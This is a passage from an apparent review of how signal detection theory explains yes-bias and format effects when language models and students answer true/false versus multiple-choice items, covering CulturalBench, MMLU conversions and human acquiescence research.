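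Some evidence suggests that language models break this assumption. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small open models answer factual questions and used the probability each model gave to its own wording as the evidence. The evidence was more widely spread for right answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. In the most extreme case, the spread for wrong answers was about half that for right ones. The models wrote these answers themselves, so the figures may not carry over to true and false statements. Even so, a small difference in d′ between two models with very different leanings is weak evidence that one of them knows more.

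### Predicting the multiple-choice score

The same theory predicts how often a model with a given d′ should choose the right option in a multiple-choice item. Choosing requires no threshold, so the prediction depends on d′ but not on c.

Put the centre of the evidence for distractors at 0 and the centre of the evidence for keys at d′, both with a spread of 1. Suppose that the key of one item happens to produce evidence *x*. The chance that one distractor produces less is Φ(*x*), and the chance that three independent distractors all produce less is Φ(*x*)³. Averaging this over all the values that *x* can take gives the expected accuracy:

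four-option accuracy = ∫ φ(*x* − d′) Φ(*x*)³ d*x*

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. For a d′ of 1.53, the result is about 0.71. With only two options, the formula simplifies to Φ(d′/√2), which gives about 0.86.

All three models in the table should therefore score about 71% on the original items, although their true-false gaps range from −30 to +30 points. Scores from different formats can't be compared directly, because the same knowledge produces a different score in each format. The model without a leaning gets 78% of single statements right, 86% of two-option items and 71% of four-option items.

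The prediction also assumes that the four options give independent amounts of evidence, that the distractors are equally strong, and that the model does not favour a position such as A. Finally, it assumes that an option produces the same evidence next to the others as it does alone. This last assumption often fails for real items, because a model can eliminate weak options or recognise a set it has memorised, and both raise the multiple-choice score above the prediction.

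Cacioli made a related comparison and got two different estimates. He gave the models 2,000 trivia questions with four options each and converted their accuracy into d′ with the same formula. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 97.5% correctly, which gives a d′ of 3.31, but his estimate from the probabilities of the model's own written answers was about 1.4. The comparison is an imperfect test of the formula because writing an answer is a different task from judging a statement. The software that chose the distractors may also have chosen easy ones, and when accuracy is near 100%, a few errors change d′ a lot. Still, 0.71 is better used as a reference point than as a forecast. If a model with a d′ of 1.53 on single statements gets 90% of the original items right, the options are probably helping it.

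### Requiring every judgement to be right

Chiu and colleagues count a *CulturalBench* item as correct only if all four judgements on it are right, a rule that favours models with a moderate leaning to "false". The scores that follow are calculated for the invented models in the table.

If the four judgements are independent, the chance of getting them all right is *H* × (1 − *F*)³. This is 0.90 × 0.60³, or about 0.19, for the model that leans to "true", and 0.60 × 0.90³, or about 0.44, for the model that leans to "false". For the model with no leaning, it is 0.78⁴, or about 0.37. The model that leans to "false" therefore scores higher than an unbiased model with the same knowledge, and more than twice as high as the model that leans to "true".

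This happens because each item gives the model three chances to accept a false form and only one to reject a true form. At this level of knowledge, the best possible score is about 0.44, reached when c is a little under +0.5. The model that leans to "false" is almost exactly at that value, and a much stronger leaning would lower its score.

A rule that uses one true and one false form per item, like that of Zhao and colleagues, doesn't have this problem. The chance of getting both forms right is *H* × (1 − *F*), which is 0.54 for a model that leans toward either answer and 0.61 for a model with no leaning.

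Judgements on the same item are unlikely to be independent. A model that has learned the capital of Japan will tend to get all four statements right, and one that hasn't may get several wrong. If each model's mistakes all fell on the same 40% of items, the most they could overlap, both leaning models would score 0.60 under the four-statement rule. The advantage of leaning to "false" therefore depends on how much the mistakes overlap.

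### Easy and hard distractors

The most serious limit of these measures is that a leaning and a change in statement difficulty can affect them in the same way. The measure c gives the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moves if the distractors become easier or harder.

Imagine a model that always answers "true" when its evidence is above zero and "false" when it is below. True forms give it evidence centred on +1. The threshold never moves, and only the distractors change:

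| Distractors | Centre of their evidence | *H* | *F* | True-false gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | −0.25 | 0.84 | 0.40 | +24 points | 1.25 | −0.38 |
| Medium | −1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Easy | −2 | 0.84 | 0.02 | −14 points | 3.00 | +0.50 |

The model seems to lean to "true" with hard distractors such as Kyoto and to "false" with easy ones such as Washington. A designer who used only one of these sets could not tell that the threshold had stayed at zero. The table also shows d′ rising as the distractors get easier, but this helps only someone who can compare the sets. With medium distractors, a model that knew less and did lean to "true" could produce exactly the *H* and *F* of the top row.

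More elaborate formulas can't fix this, because one set of statements gives only two numbers, *H* and *F*, and there are three unknowns. These are how strong the evidence is for true forms, how strong it is for false forms, and where the threshold is.

Research on perception has the same problem. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, simulated people judging whether a line was long or short under a visual illusion, in which arrow-like tails at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. The simulated people kept their threshold fixed halfway between the two real lengths, and only the apparent lengths changed. The illusion changed c but not d′, just as a preference for one answer would. Witt and colleagues list several published studies that took a change in c as proof that an effect changed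 people's decisions rather than what they saw.

One solution is to give the model the same statements in two conditions, for instance with the answer words reversed. The difficulty of the facts then stays much the same, so a change in c has to come from something else. Dong and colleagues point out that c from a single condition also includes any preference for a particular word, such as "No".

Dong and colleagues instead fixed the strength of the evidence in advance. Their questions describe a physical situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and ask whether using the tool would be wise. A rule scores how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room. The correct answer is "yes" if the score is above zero, so the boundary is the same for every model. Of the 21 models whose threshold the researchers could measure well, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule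 warranted.

The score is the researchers' measure of the evidence, though, and models may weigh the evidence differently. No model reliably answered "yes" more often when the tool helped a lot than when it helped a little. The thresholds also hardly predicted c on three of four other benchmarks, as one would expect if c depends on the statements as well as the model. Exam items are harder still to score, because there is no rule for how plausible Kyoto is as the capital of Japan.

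### Rates near 0 or 1

The formulas fail when a model makes no mistakes of one kind, because *z* is infinite for a share of 0 or 1. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of "true" answers and 1 to the number of statements, separately for true and false forms. A model that accepts all 20 true forms then has an *H* of 20.5/21, or 0.976. Stanislaw and Todorov note that advocates of this correction always apply it, though some researchers do so only when a share is 0 or 1.

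The correction makes the calculation possible but adds no information about the model. A perfect score on 20 true forms gives a *z*(*H*) of about 2.0, while a perfect score on 1,000 gives about 3.3. The number of statements the designer used therefore determines a large part of both d′ and c.

Ranjan and colleagues ran into this in an experiment on whether models can tell their own words from a user's. Six models worked with pairs of words. In some pairs the user supplied both words, and in others the model made up the second one. The model then said where the second word had come from. In the first experiment, every model recognised all of its own words, so the hit rate was 1.00 for each of them, or about 0.997 after correction. That fixes *z*(*H*) at about 2.75:

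d′ = 2.75 − *z*(*F*)

c = −½[2.75 + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) now both depend only on the false-alarm rate, *F*, and c equals d′/2 − 2.75. Any model that wrongly claims fewer of the user's words will therefore seem both more sensitive and less biased, and the data can't show which is true. In one version of the test, Gemma 3 12B correctly attributed only 47.9% of the user's words, so its false-alarm rate was about 0.52, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. That would normally indicate excellent sensitivity, but the model was close to chance on half of the test. Ranjan and colleagues say that neither measure can separate sensitivity from bias in this experiment.

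A strong model could show a gap on an easy set of true/false statements even if it has no leaning toward "true". If it accepts every true form and rejects 95% of the false ones, its gap is +5 points, but the errors may only mean that a few distractors were hard. Harder true forms would help distinguish these explanations more than a better correction would.

### Probabilities and reasonable leanings

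P(True), the probability that a model gives to the answer "true", shows how close the decision was, which the answer alone does not. The probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the statements are true. For example, about 70% of the statements with a P(True) of about 70% should be true.

Calibration is different from sensitivity. Cacioli points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated and have no ability to tell right from wrong. For example, a model that gives every statement in a balanced set a P(True) of 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half of the statements are true.

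A model can also rank statements perfectly but answer as if it couldn't tell true from false. Suppose it gives every true form a P(True) of 40% and every false form 10%. Every true form ranks above every false one, but the model is badly calibrated, since all the statements at 40% are true. If it answers "true" only above 50%, it rejects everything, so *H* and *F* are both zero. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers take d′ to be zero in this case as well. Moving the threshold to 25% would give the model a perfect score.

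For this reason, researchers who have the probabilities often calculate the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true form gets a higher P(True) than a randomly chosen false form. It is 0.5 for a model that can't tell them apart and 1 for a model that ranks every true form above every false one. It doesn't depend on where the threshold is. Hard distractors still lower it, so it measures knowledge of a particular set of statements.

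Leaning to "false" can also be the right thing to do. If a designer converts every option of a four-option item, only a quarter of the statements are true, and a judge who knows this should demand more evidence before answering "true". Let *p* be the share of true statements. With normal curves of equal width, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is

c = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / d′

The value of c that maximizes accuracy is zero for a balanced set. When only a quarter of the statements are true (*p* = 0.25), it is about +0.72 for the d′ of 1.53 used above. A judge with that c accepts only 52% of true forms and rejects 93% of false ones, a gap of −41 points. Its overall accuracy is 83%, compared with 78% for a judge with the same knowledge and a c of zero. A large negative gap can therefore come from a judge that is making the best use of its evidence, which includes what it has reason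 to expect about the mix of statements. Such a gap is not a bias toward answering "no". On a balanced set, the same expectation would be wrong and would lower the judge's accuracy by about 5 points.

A model that sees one statement at a time can't know what share of the statements are true unless the prompt includes that information. Laubrock tested how models use such information. He asked six open models whether German texts were written by a person or by AI, and told them what share of each to expect. He tested the models before and after the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If the expected share of AI texts falls from a half to a quarter, the odds of AI authorship before reading a text fall from 1:1 to 1:3, so an ideal judge's odds after reading it should also fall to a third of their previous value. The models adjusted by less than this before the extra training,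 and most adjusted by more than this after it. If the same holds for factual statements, telling an assistant that most of them are false would make it lean toward "false" more than the information justifies.

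## What true/false tests show about people

In the 1920s and early 1930s, several researchers noticed that students tend to write "true" when in doubt. Lee Cronbach, an American educational psychologist, worked out in the 1940s how this affects test scores. *Manipulating Response Set in the True-False Test* (Knight, 1972) reviews Cronbach's papers one by one.

### Cronbach's students

In 1941 Cronbach compared multiple-choice tests with true/false tests and counted how often each student answered "true". Students got more of the true forms right than the false forms, a positive true-false gap. But their scores on the false forms were more consistent and a better guide to what they knew. A year later he confirmed this, and found that some students consistently leaned towards "true" more than others. He also tried new test instructions, but they didn't remove this tendency.

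Primi, De Fruyt and colleagues (2019), in *True or False?*, quote the explanation he gave in 1946. A leaning affects an answer only when the student is unsure of it. Weak students are unsure more often, so guessing "true" raises their scores on true forms and lowers them on false forms. Suppose one student knows 80% of the statements and another knows 20%, and both answer "true" to 70% of the statements they don't know:

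| Student | True forms right | False forms right | True-false gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 80% | 94% | 86% | +8 points |
| Knows 20% | 76% | 44% | +32 points |

The false forms put the students 42 points apart and the true forms only 18. Without the leaning, the difference would be 30 points on both. If *k* is the share of statements a student knows and *g* is the chance of guessing "true" on the rest, the gap is (1 − *k*)(2*g* − 1). The two students guess in exactly the same way, yet the weaker one has four times the gap. A difference in gap between two people, or two models, may therefore come from what they know. (This calculation treats every answer as either known or guessed, which is cruder than the graded evidence of signal detection theory.)

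Cronbach also showed that the mix of true and false statements affects scores. On a test with five true and five false statements, a student who knows nothing and marks seven of the ten "true" can score from 2 to 8. If seven of the statements are true, the same student can score from 4 to 10.

Primi and colleagues tested his idea using a questionnaire about personality and social skills answered by 12,987 pupils in São Paulo. Scores built only from statements like "I get distracted very easily", where agreeing counts against the pupil, predicted results in language and mathematics almost twice as well as scores built only from favourable statements. When the researchers corrected for each pupil's general readiness to agree, the two became more alike. This fits Cronbach's account only loosely, because a personality statement has no right answer. Pupils who agree with everything also tend to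 do worse at school, which can inflate the prediction from unfavourable statements and weaken the prediction from favourable ones.

By 1950 Cronbach had concluded that the leaning toward "true" was a stable trait, much like a personality trait. Knight suspected that it came from the test. She wrote two-option multiple-choice items, turned them into true/false statements, and gave different groups of students different versions. Playing down "true" in the instructions reduced the leaning, but putting stronger emphasis on "false" increased it. The leaning almost vanished among students who took the multiple-choice version. They slightly preferred the second option, but so inconsistently that Knight counted it as little or no bias. This result would be expected if a general readiness to say "true" cancels out when people compare options.

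### The classroom polls

A much larger set of answers comes from an online summer internship programme, where speakers paused their sessions to give students short true/false polls. Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias*, used the lecture transcripts to establish the correct answers to 507 of these statements. They then analysed the 1,575 students who had answered at least ten. On average, these students answered "true" 59.5% of the time, although 54.6% of the correct answers were "false", and 77% of the students leaned towards "true". The mean share of correct answers was 0.769 on true statements and 0.640 on false ones, a gap of 13 points. A single person with these accuracies would have a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.19, which is a mild leaning towards "true".

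The polls can't show that the students would have leaned towards "true" on equally difficult true and false statements. Nobody judged both a true and a false version of the same fact, and speakers had made some of the false statements by adding an error to something they had just taught. For example, 45% of students answered "true" to the false statement that a "golden cage" is a job with high motivation factors and low hygiene factors (in management theory, hygiene factors are things like pay). A student who half-remembered the definition could easily have made this mistake without any general tendency to agree.

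Sharma and colleagues tried to rule out some alternative explanations. After they controlled for the purpose of each poll, such as recalling a fact or catching inattention, the odds of a wrong answer were still 1.79 times as high for false statements as for true ones. The gap was also almost the same whether many or few students answered a poll. But polls with the same purpose can still differ in how easy their errors are to spot.

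The 77% figure isn't conclusive either, because most students would also answer "true" more than half the time if the false statements were unusually plausible. Sharma and colleagues make no causal claim about any individual answer.

The answer key is a smaller problem. The researchers reread the transcript only for the 90 polls where most students disagreed with the key, and they corrected 28 answers. They would have missed any wrong answer that most students agreed with. Since students lean towards "true", most such errors would be false statements labelled true, which would widen the gap. These errors can't explain much of the gap, because the result also held on the 353 statements with the most certain answers. The polls were also ungraded, so some students may have clicked "true" without much thought.

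### Judging every option

Some teachers use the multiple-true-false format, which keeps an item's stem and all four options but asks students to mark each option true or false. This is close to the conversion used with language models, except that students still see the options together.

In *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format*, Couch, Hubbard and Brassil (2018) compared multiple-choice and multiple-true-false questions in the exams of an introductory biology course. They wrote 36 questions, each with one true and three false options, and gave each question to about half of the 194 students in one format and to the rest in the other.

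| Option | Chose it as the answer | Marked it true |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 67% | 81% |
| Most popular distractor | 20% | 39% |
| Second distractor | 9% | 31% |
| Third distractor | 4% | 23% |

Many students who would have picked the right answer also believed something false. On average, 67% chose the right answer, but only 36% judged all four options correctly. On a question about how enzymes speed up reactions, the figures were 95% and 49%. A teacher who saw only the 95% would have thought almost the whole class understood the subject.

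The drop from 67% to 36% is less alarming than it looks, because judging four statements correctly is harder than choosing one correct option. The students accepted 81% of the true forms and, on average, 31% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.37. The formula for choosing among four options converts that d′ to a predicted multiple-choice score of about 67%, which is what the students got. The match may be partly luck, since the distractors weren't equally strong and the calculation pools all the students. Still, the same knowledge could easily produce both scores.

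The true-false gap in these exams was +12 points, close to the gap in the classroom polls. Couch and colleagues knew that a leaning toward answering "true" might contribute to the gap. They gave the students practice in the format and mixed in questions with two or three true options, so that marking everything true would not be a good strategy.

In a second analysis of the same exams, Brassil and Couch (2019), in *Multiple-true-false questions reveal more thoroughly the complexity of student thinking*, fitted a statistical model to both sets of answers. In the model, some students know whether each of the four options is true, others know the key but also believe the most tempting distractor, and the rest weigh each option by how attractive it seems. Replacing this last group with students who guess at random made the model fit much worse, and adding random guessers to the model did not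 really improve the fit. Cronbach had similarly written in 1941 that even a student without knowledge reacts to the "tone and general character of the statement".

Brassil and Couch also found a small tendency to mark exactly two options true. It varied more by question than by student, whereas a stable personal trait would vary more by student. Students may also have learned to expect two true options, since that was roughly the average in that part of the exam. However, their model could not have detected a general readiness to say "true", because it uses one attractiveness value per option for both formats. Such a readiness cancels out in multiple choice, so it would be included in the model's attractiveness values.

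### The size of the effect in surveys

Survey researchers can avoid the problem of unequal statements by asking about both a claim and its opposite. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, pools many such studies and estimates the average effect of acquiescence at about 10%. Across ten studies, 52% of people on average agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Braun looked for this same effect in language models.

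The difference between 52% and 42% is the survey equivalent of a true-false gap, and it is similar to the 12 and 13 points from the biology exams and the polls. But most of the surveys asked about attitudes and personality, and the exam and poll figures include any difference in difficulty. Krosnick describes comparable acquiescence in true/false and yes/no questions. On factual questions, people are right more often when the answer is "yes" or "true", and when they say they are guessing, they choose "true" more often than "false".

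He also reports that the correlation between a person's acquiescence at two times is about 0.75 after one month but only about 0.35 after four years. Cronbach was therefore partly right that acquiescence is a lasting trait, though Knight's experiment shows that the test matters too.

### Why people lean towards "yes"

People may agree with a statement because agreeing is usually more polite than disagreeing, or because they defer to an interviewer who seems to have higher status. Psychologists add that some people are more agreeable than others. The evidence for these explanations is mixed. Some studies found more acquiescence among people of lower social status, but Krosnick counts as many that did not, and the links with personality are weak.

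A system that had learned polite agreement from human text should accept a claim more readily when a person asserts it than when it appears in a list of exam statements. It should also answer "no" when the question is worded so that "no" expresses agreement.

**Acceptance before rejection.** Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025), in *Supporting comprehension*, give an explanation based on mental effort, in which people accept a statement automatically as they take it in and need a further step to reject it. Krosnick describes a similar process, in which people look first for reasons to agree and may tire before they reach the reasons to disagree. He considers the evidence for low effort as the cause much stronger than the evidence for deference. Acquiescence increases when questions are hard or people are tired, and is more common among people with weaker cognitive skills. However, people acquiesce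 no more on topics that matter less to them, which doesn't fit this explanation.

If a language model worked this way, it should lean towards "true" most on difficult statements, and less when it writes out reasons for and against before answering. There is less reason to expect this than to expect politeness, because text mostly records people's conclusions and seldom the effort of reaching them. A model could learn the conclusions without learning anything like the two steps.

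People may also say "yes" out of habit, because they hear it more often than "no" in reply to questions. Bhatt and Ivanova set out to test this explanation on language models. Some of the human evidence suggests that people favor certain answers even when there is no claim to agree with. In *Response tendency in a questionnaire without questions*, 197 Dutch psychology students received answer options with no questions attached, and they preferred "yes" to "no" and "true" to "false". They also preferred "satisfied" to "dissatisfied", so they may have been choosing whatever sounded positive.

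Training can also bias people towards either answer. Knight describes experiments in which students answered ambiguous statements and then heard the supposedly correct response. Those who kept hearing "true" answered "true" to such statements in a later test, and those who kept hearing "false" answered "false". She also cites perception studies from 1940 in which people usually leaned towards reporting that a stimulus was absent, until the instructions stressed "yes".

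If habit is the cause, a system trained on human text should favour whichever word most often follows similar questions there, which could be "no". This bias could differ between "yes or no" and "true or false", or between languages, and it should remain when the question has no content. Habit would be hard to separate completely from politeness, though, because people who say "yes" out of courtesy also contribute to the training text.

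## Multiple-choice and true/false scores on the same items

The biology students' score fell from 67% on multiple-choice questions to 36% when they had to judge all four options correctly. Several research groups have given language models the same items in both formats and also found large drops. They explained the drops in different ways, but part of each drop comes from the scoring alone.

### CulturalBench

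CulturalBench contains 1,696 items about food, greetings and other customs in 45 regions of the world. In the easy version, a model picks one of four options. For the hard version, Chiu and colleagues turned the items into 6,784 true/false judgements, four per item, and gave credit for an item only if the model got all four right. Random guessing scores 25% on the easy version and 6.25% on the hard one.

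OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024 that reasons before it answers, scored 89.6% on the multiple-choice version and about 61% on the hard version, which uses true/false statements. Other leading models of the time scored as low as 28.7% on the hard version. The human baseline was 92.4% on both versions. Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked cultural knowledge and that the multiple-choice format had hidden this.

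Matching the options to the name of the country, such as kimonos to Japan, earns 40.4% on the multiple-choice items without using the rest of the question, which supports their view. But this shortcut can't have helped o1 much. Suppose a model knows some of the items and uses the shortcut on the rest. To reach 89.6%, it must know about 83% of the items, compared with about 86% if it guesses at random on the rest. The shortcut therefore makes up for only 3 or 4 percentage points of knowledge, though it could help a weak model much more. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* proposes a score designed to isolate how much the question contributes to a model's choice.

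*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) supports the same suspicion of multiple choice, though it did not use true/false statements. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and also had people grade the models' answers for accuracy, richness and quality of language. Most models already showed a severe lack of cultural knowledge in English, and prompting them in Igbo, a language of Nigeria, mainly made their language worse. The researchers concluded that multiple-choice questions can make pattern-matching look like understanding.

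Models also did badly on CulturalBench items with several correct answers, such as the one about Chinese utensils, where they tended to choose only one. These 142 items are 8% of the total, so a model that failed all of them would lose only about 8 points. A model that accepts chopsticks but rejects the spoon has wrongly answered "false" to a true statement. That error would look like a bias toward answering "false", but the model may instead be assuming that each question has one answer.

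### Three other explanations for the drop

Stricter scoring could explain nearly all of o1's drop. Under the signal detection formula for choosing among four options, a multiple-choice score of 89.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.4. A model with that d′ and no leaning toward true or false would judge about 89% of single statements correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all four statements right on about 62% of items, close to o1's score of about 61%.

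The match may be partly luck. Errors on the same item probably overlap, which would raise the prediction, and shortcuts may have inflated the multiple-choice score. Still, a 28-point drop doesn't by itself show that the multiple-choice score was too high as a measure of o1's knowledge.

The human baseline seems to contradict this, because people's scores did not drop at all. By the same calculation, someone who picks the right option 92.4% of the time should get all four judgements right on only about 68% of items. Either people's mistakes fell almost entirely on the same items or, more likely, the researchers used one set of human answers for both versions. In the second case, the baseline can't show how people would do on separate statements.

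A bias toward answering true or false would also lower the score, as would being unable to compare options. Published scores for whole items can't separate these causes. The table shows three invented models that all score 61% under the four-judgement rule, assuming independent errors and one correct option per item.

| Possible cause | True forms right | False forms right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
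| Occasional errors of both kinds | 88.5% | 88.5% | 61% |
| Leaning to "true", or hard distractors | 98% | 85.5% | 61% |
| Leaning to "false", or unfamiliar keys | 63% | 99% | 61% |

Separate accuracies on the true and false forms would show which row is closest to o1. A researcher would also need P(True) for each statement to tell a leaning towards one answer from a difference in difficulty between the forms. If the correct option still had the highest P(True) of the four in about 90% of items, the model would have kept the knowledge it used in the multiple-choice version. If the correct option ranked first much less often, the model had probably relied on seeing the options together. Another test would be to show all four options at once and ask for a judgement on each, as in the biology exams, which would keep the strict scoring and let the model compare the options again.

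Newer scores on the hard version are mostly for small and medium-sized open models. Wizwand's *Cultural Reasoning on CulturalBench-Hard (CB-H) (test)*, a collection of results from April 2026, lists Qwen3-32B at 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B at 34.8%. A method called C-Mining raised these scores to 47.0% and 40.8%. Wizwand's *Cultural alignment* list ranks another method, CAReDiO, first at 63.5%, slightly above o1.

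A 6-point gain on this test does not necessarily mean that a model knows more. The four-judgement rule favours a moderate leaning towards "false", so a method could raise a model's score just by making it more reluctant to answer "true".

### Items a model answers correctly in every order

Other benchmarks also have separate results for true and false forms. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested seven models on questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark. They chose questions that test knowledge rather than reasoning. For each model, they kept only the items it answered correctly in every option order, which removes lucky guesses based on position. They then turned each option into a yes-or-no question, leaving out options such as "None of the above".

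If a model knew these answers securely, it should have scored close to 100% on both kinds of statement. These are the results without worked examples:

| Model | MMLU true forms | MMLU false forms | MMLU gap | MedMCQA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | +55.5 | +50.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | +49.6 | +39.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | +31.9 | +28.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | +27.7 | +16.6 |
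| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | +22.1 | +8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | +19.1 | +6.7 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 70.3% | 52.5% | +17.8 | +14.7 |

All seven models did better on true forms. LLaMA 3 70B accepted more than half of the wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly in every order of the options. Adding two worked examples, one with each answer, changed the MMLU gap only slightly, from 22 to 26 points for GPT-4o and from 56 to 54 for LLaMA 3 70B. These models are old, so the figures mainly show how models behaved in 2023 and 2024.

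Keeping only the items a model gets right creates part of this gap. The unbiased model from the earlier table judges 78% of true forms and 78% of false forms correctly. On the items where it has stronger evidence for the key than for any of the three distractors, it accepts about 93% of the true forms and rejects about 83% of the false ones. The false forms score lower because the evidence for a distractor can be weaker than that for the key and still exceed the threshold for accepting a statement. An unbiased model would therefore show a gap of about 9 points in this experiment, which is as large as GPT-4o's gap on the medical items but much smaller than the gaps of the LLaMA 3 models.

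Some of the statements may also have been unsuitable, such as any from "best answer" items. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) separately checks each rewritten item and rejects statements that could be both true and false or that add a condition missing from the original. Unsuitable statements could help explain why every model had a larger gap on MMLU than on MedMCQA. A leaning of the same strength on both benchmarks would produce that difference only if the distractors also differed.

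### Choosing the least incorrect option

Wang and colleagues suggest that models choose the option that seems least incorrect and may regard others as correct too. This explanation is hard to distinguish from a yes-bias, since in both cases the correct option ranks first and some distractors pass the threshold for "yes". Some of the researchers' other tests help separate the two because they don't involve the word "yes".

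One experiment replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", so a model had to reject the other three options. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" for 60.3% of the MMLU items and LLaMA 3 70B for 22.6%. A preference for the word "yes" can't explain the wrong answers, because the models chose an option instead of answering yes or no.

The results roughly agree with the true/false scores. GPT-4o rejected 73% of false forms, so it should reject all three distractors of an item 39% of the time if its errors are independent and 73% of the time if they overlap completely. Its score of 60.3% falls within this range, and five of the other six models also score within their own ranges. The ranges are wide, but the agreement suggests that the two tests measure largely the same weakness.

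GPT-3.5 is the exception. It chose "None of the above" for 23.7% of items, and its range is 32% to 69%. With worked examples in which "None of the above" was correct, its score rose to 48.5%, so it may have been biased against choosing that phrase. The same examples lowered LLaMA 2 13B's score from 17.2% to 6.7%.

In a related test, Wang and colleagues replaced the key with meaningless text and told the models that they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so for about 60% of the items and GPT-4o mini for about 33%. The researchers left out the open models, which could hardly follow the instruction.

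The other tests are weaker evidence. For items a model had answered wrongly, the researchers asked it to select every option it considered correct. When a model selected more than one, its selection included the key 79% to 94% of the time. But this instruction implies that several options may be correct, and picking two of four at random would include the key half the time.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the wrong option that a model had chosen with meaningless text. The models then chose the key in 31% to 58% of cases, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of how strongly the wrong option had misled the models. But three plausible options remained, so guessing among them would be right 33% of the time, and several of the scores are not far above that.

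A comparison of probabilities has a similar problem. The researchers averaged the probability a model gave to "yes" on the true forms it accepted, then did the same for the strongest distractors it wrongly accepted. The distractor averages were 84% to 99% of the true-form averages. This similarity is unsurprising, since every statement in the comparison had passed the threshold for "yes".

Wang and colleagues combined the original items, the reordered ones, both kinds of statement and the versions without a correct option into a new test, MCQA+. On MMLU, LLaMA 3 8B's score fell from 75.1% to 56.8% and GPT-4o's from 82.4% to 80.7%. The average score on this mixture is a reasonable measure of how well a model handles changes of format, but it doesn't show which change lowered the score.

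### One true and one false statement

Zhao and colleagues paired each true form with a single false one to make the two formats about equally difficult, so guessing scores 25% in both. All seven models they tested scored lower on true/false questions, and the researchers concluded that models rely on superficial patterns in a familiar format.

Guessing earns the same score in both formats, but they aren't equally hard for a model that knows something. The model that judges 78% of single statements correctly should score 71% on four-option items and only 61% on pairs of statements. The table gives the MMLU results and the score each model would get on the pairs if it had the knowledge implied by its multiple-choice score, made independent errors and didn't lean toward "true" or "false".

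| Model | Multiple choice | Predicted for pairs | Actual for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 58.8% | 50% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6% | 55% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.4% | 62% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.1% | 64% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 67% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.0% | 73% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 73% | 59.5% |

The two largest open models score within about 4 points of the prediction, so it accounts for most of their drop. The smallest models score much further below it, and Qwen2.5 1.5B does little better than chance.

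GPT-4o scored about the same as Qwen2.5 72B on multiple choice but almost 10 points lower on the pairs. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 96.2% on multiple choice and 79.6% on the pairs, where the predicted score was about 88%. Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini were within a point of their predicted scores on that set.

A strong leaning toward answering "true" or "false" could produce GPT-4o's MMLU result. With the same knowledge, the model would score about 60% on the pairs if it judged 97% of one kind of statement correctly and 62% of the other. Zhao and colleagues report only whether both judgements were right, so the direction of any leaning is unknown. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was weaker on false statements, but they used a different prompt and a selected set of items.

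GPT-4o answered 56.8% of the MMLU items correctly in both formats. For 2.7%, it judged both statements correctly but chose the wrong option. For 27.9%, it chose the right option but misjudged at least one of the two statements. Random errors would produce some of these cases, as would choosing the option by elimination and a tendency to favor "true" or "false".

The experiment covered only models that don't reason at length before answering. They may therefore have scored lower on the pairs because they chose "true" or "false" before solving the problem, a tendency that Song and colleagues noticed.

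### Different questions in each format

A more recent result looks similar but comes from a weaker design. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a method of organising software teams. To compare formats, they drew 32 questions of each kind. The models averaged about 94% on questions with one correct option, 88.2% on questions with several and 87.5% on true/false questions.

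The three formats used different questions, so the true/false ones may have been harder. With 32 questions per format, a gap of 7 points is only about two questions. Running three models with three kinds of prompt makes each question's score more reliable, but it doesn't add questions. A model with the knowledge to score 94% on four-option items should get only about 92% of single statements right, which leaves about 5 points of the gap to explain.

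Vilar and colleagues describe two true/false questions that all three models got wrong by answering "true." One is "The Product Backlog might commit to a Product Goal." The answer key marks this false because Scrum's rules require the backlog, which is the team's list of work, to have such a goal. The models' answer is defensible, since the statement that a backlog "might" have a goal can still be true when it must have one.

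The other statement calls the Product Owner "the main person" responsible for engaging stakeholders. The official guide gives this job to the whole team, but many people in the industry see it as the Product Owner's. The models may have learned the popular view, in which case their answer reflects that view rather than a general tendency to agree. Because the researchers picked these questions to illustrate kinds of error, the questions don't measure how often the models accepted false statements overall.

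### A withdrawn experiment

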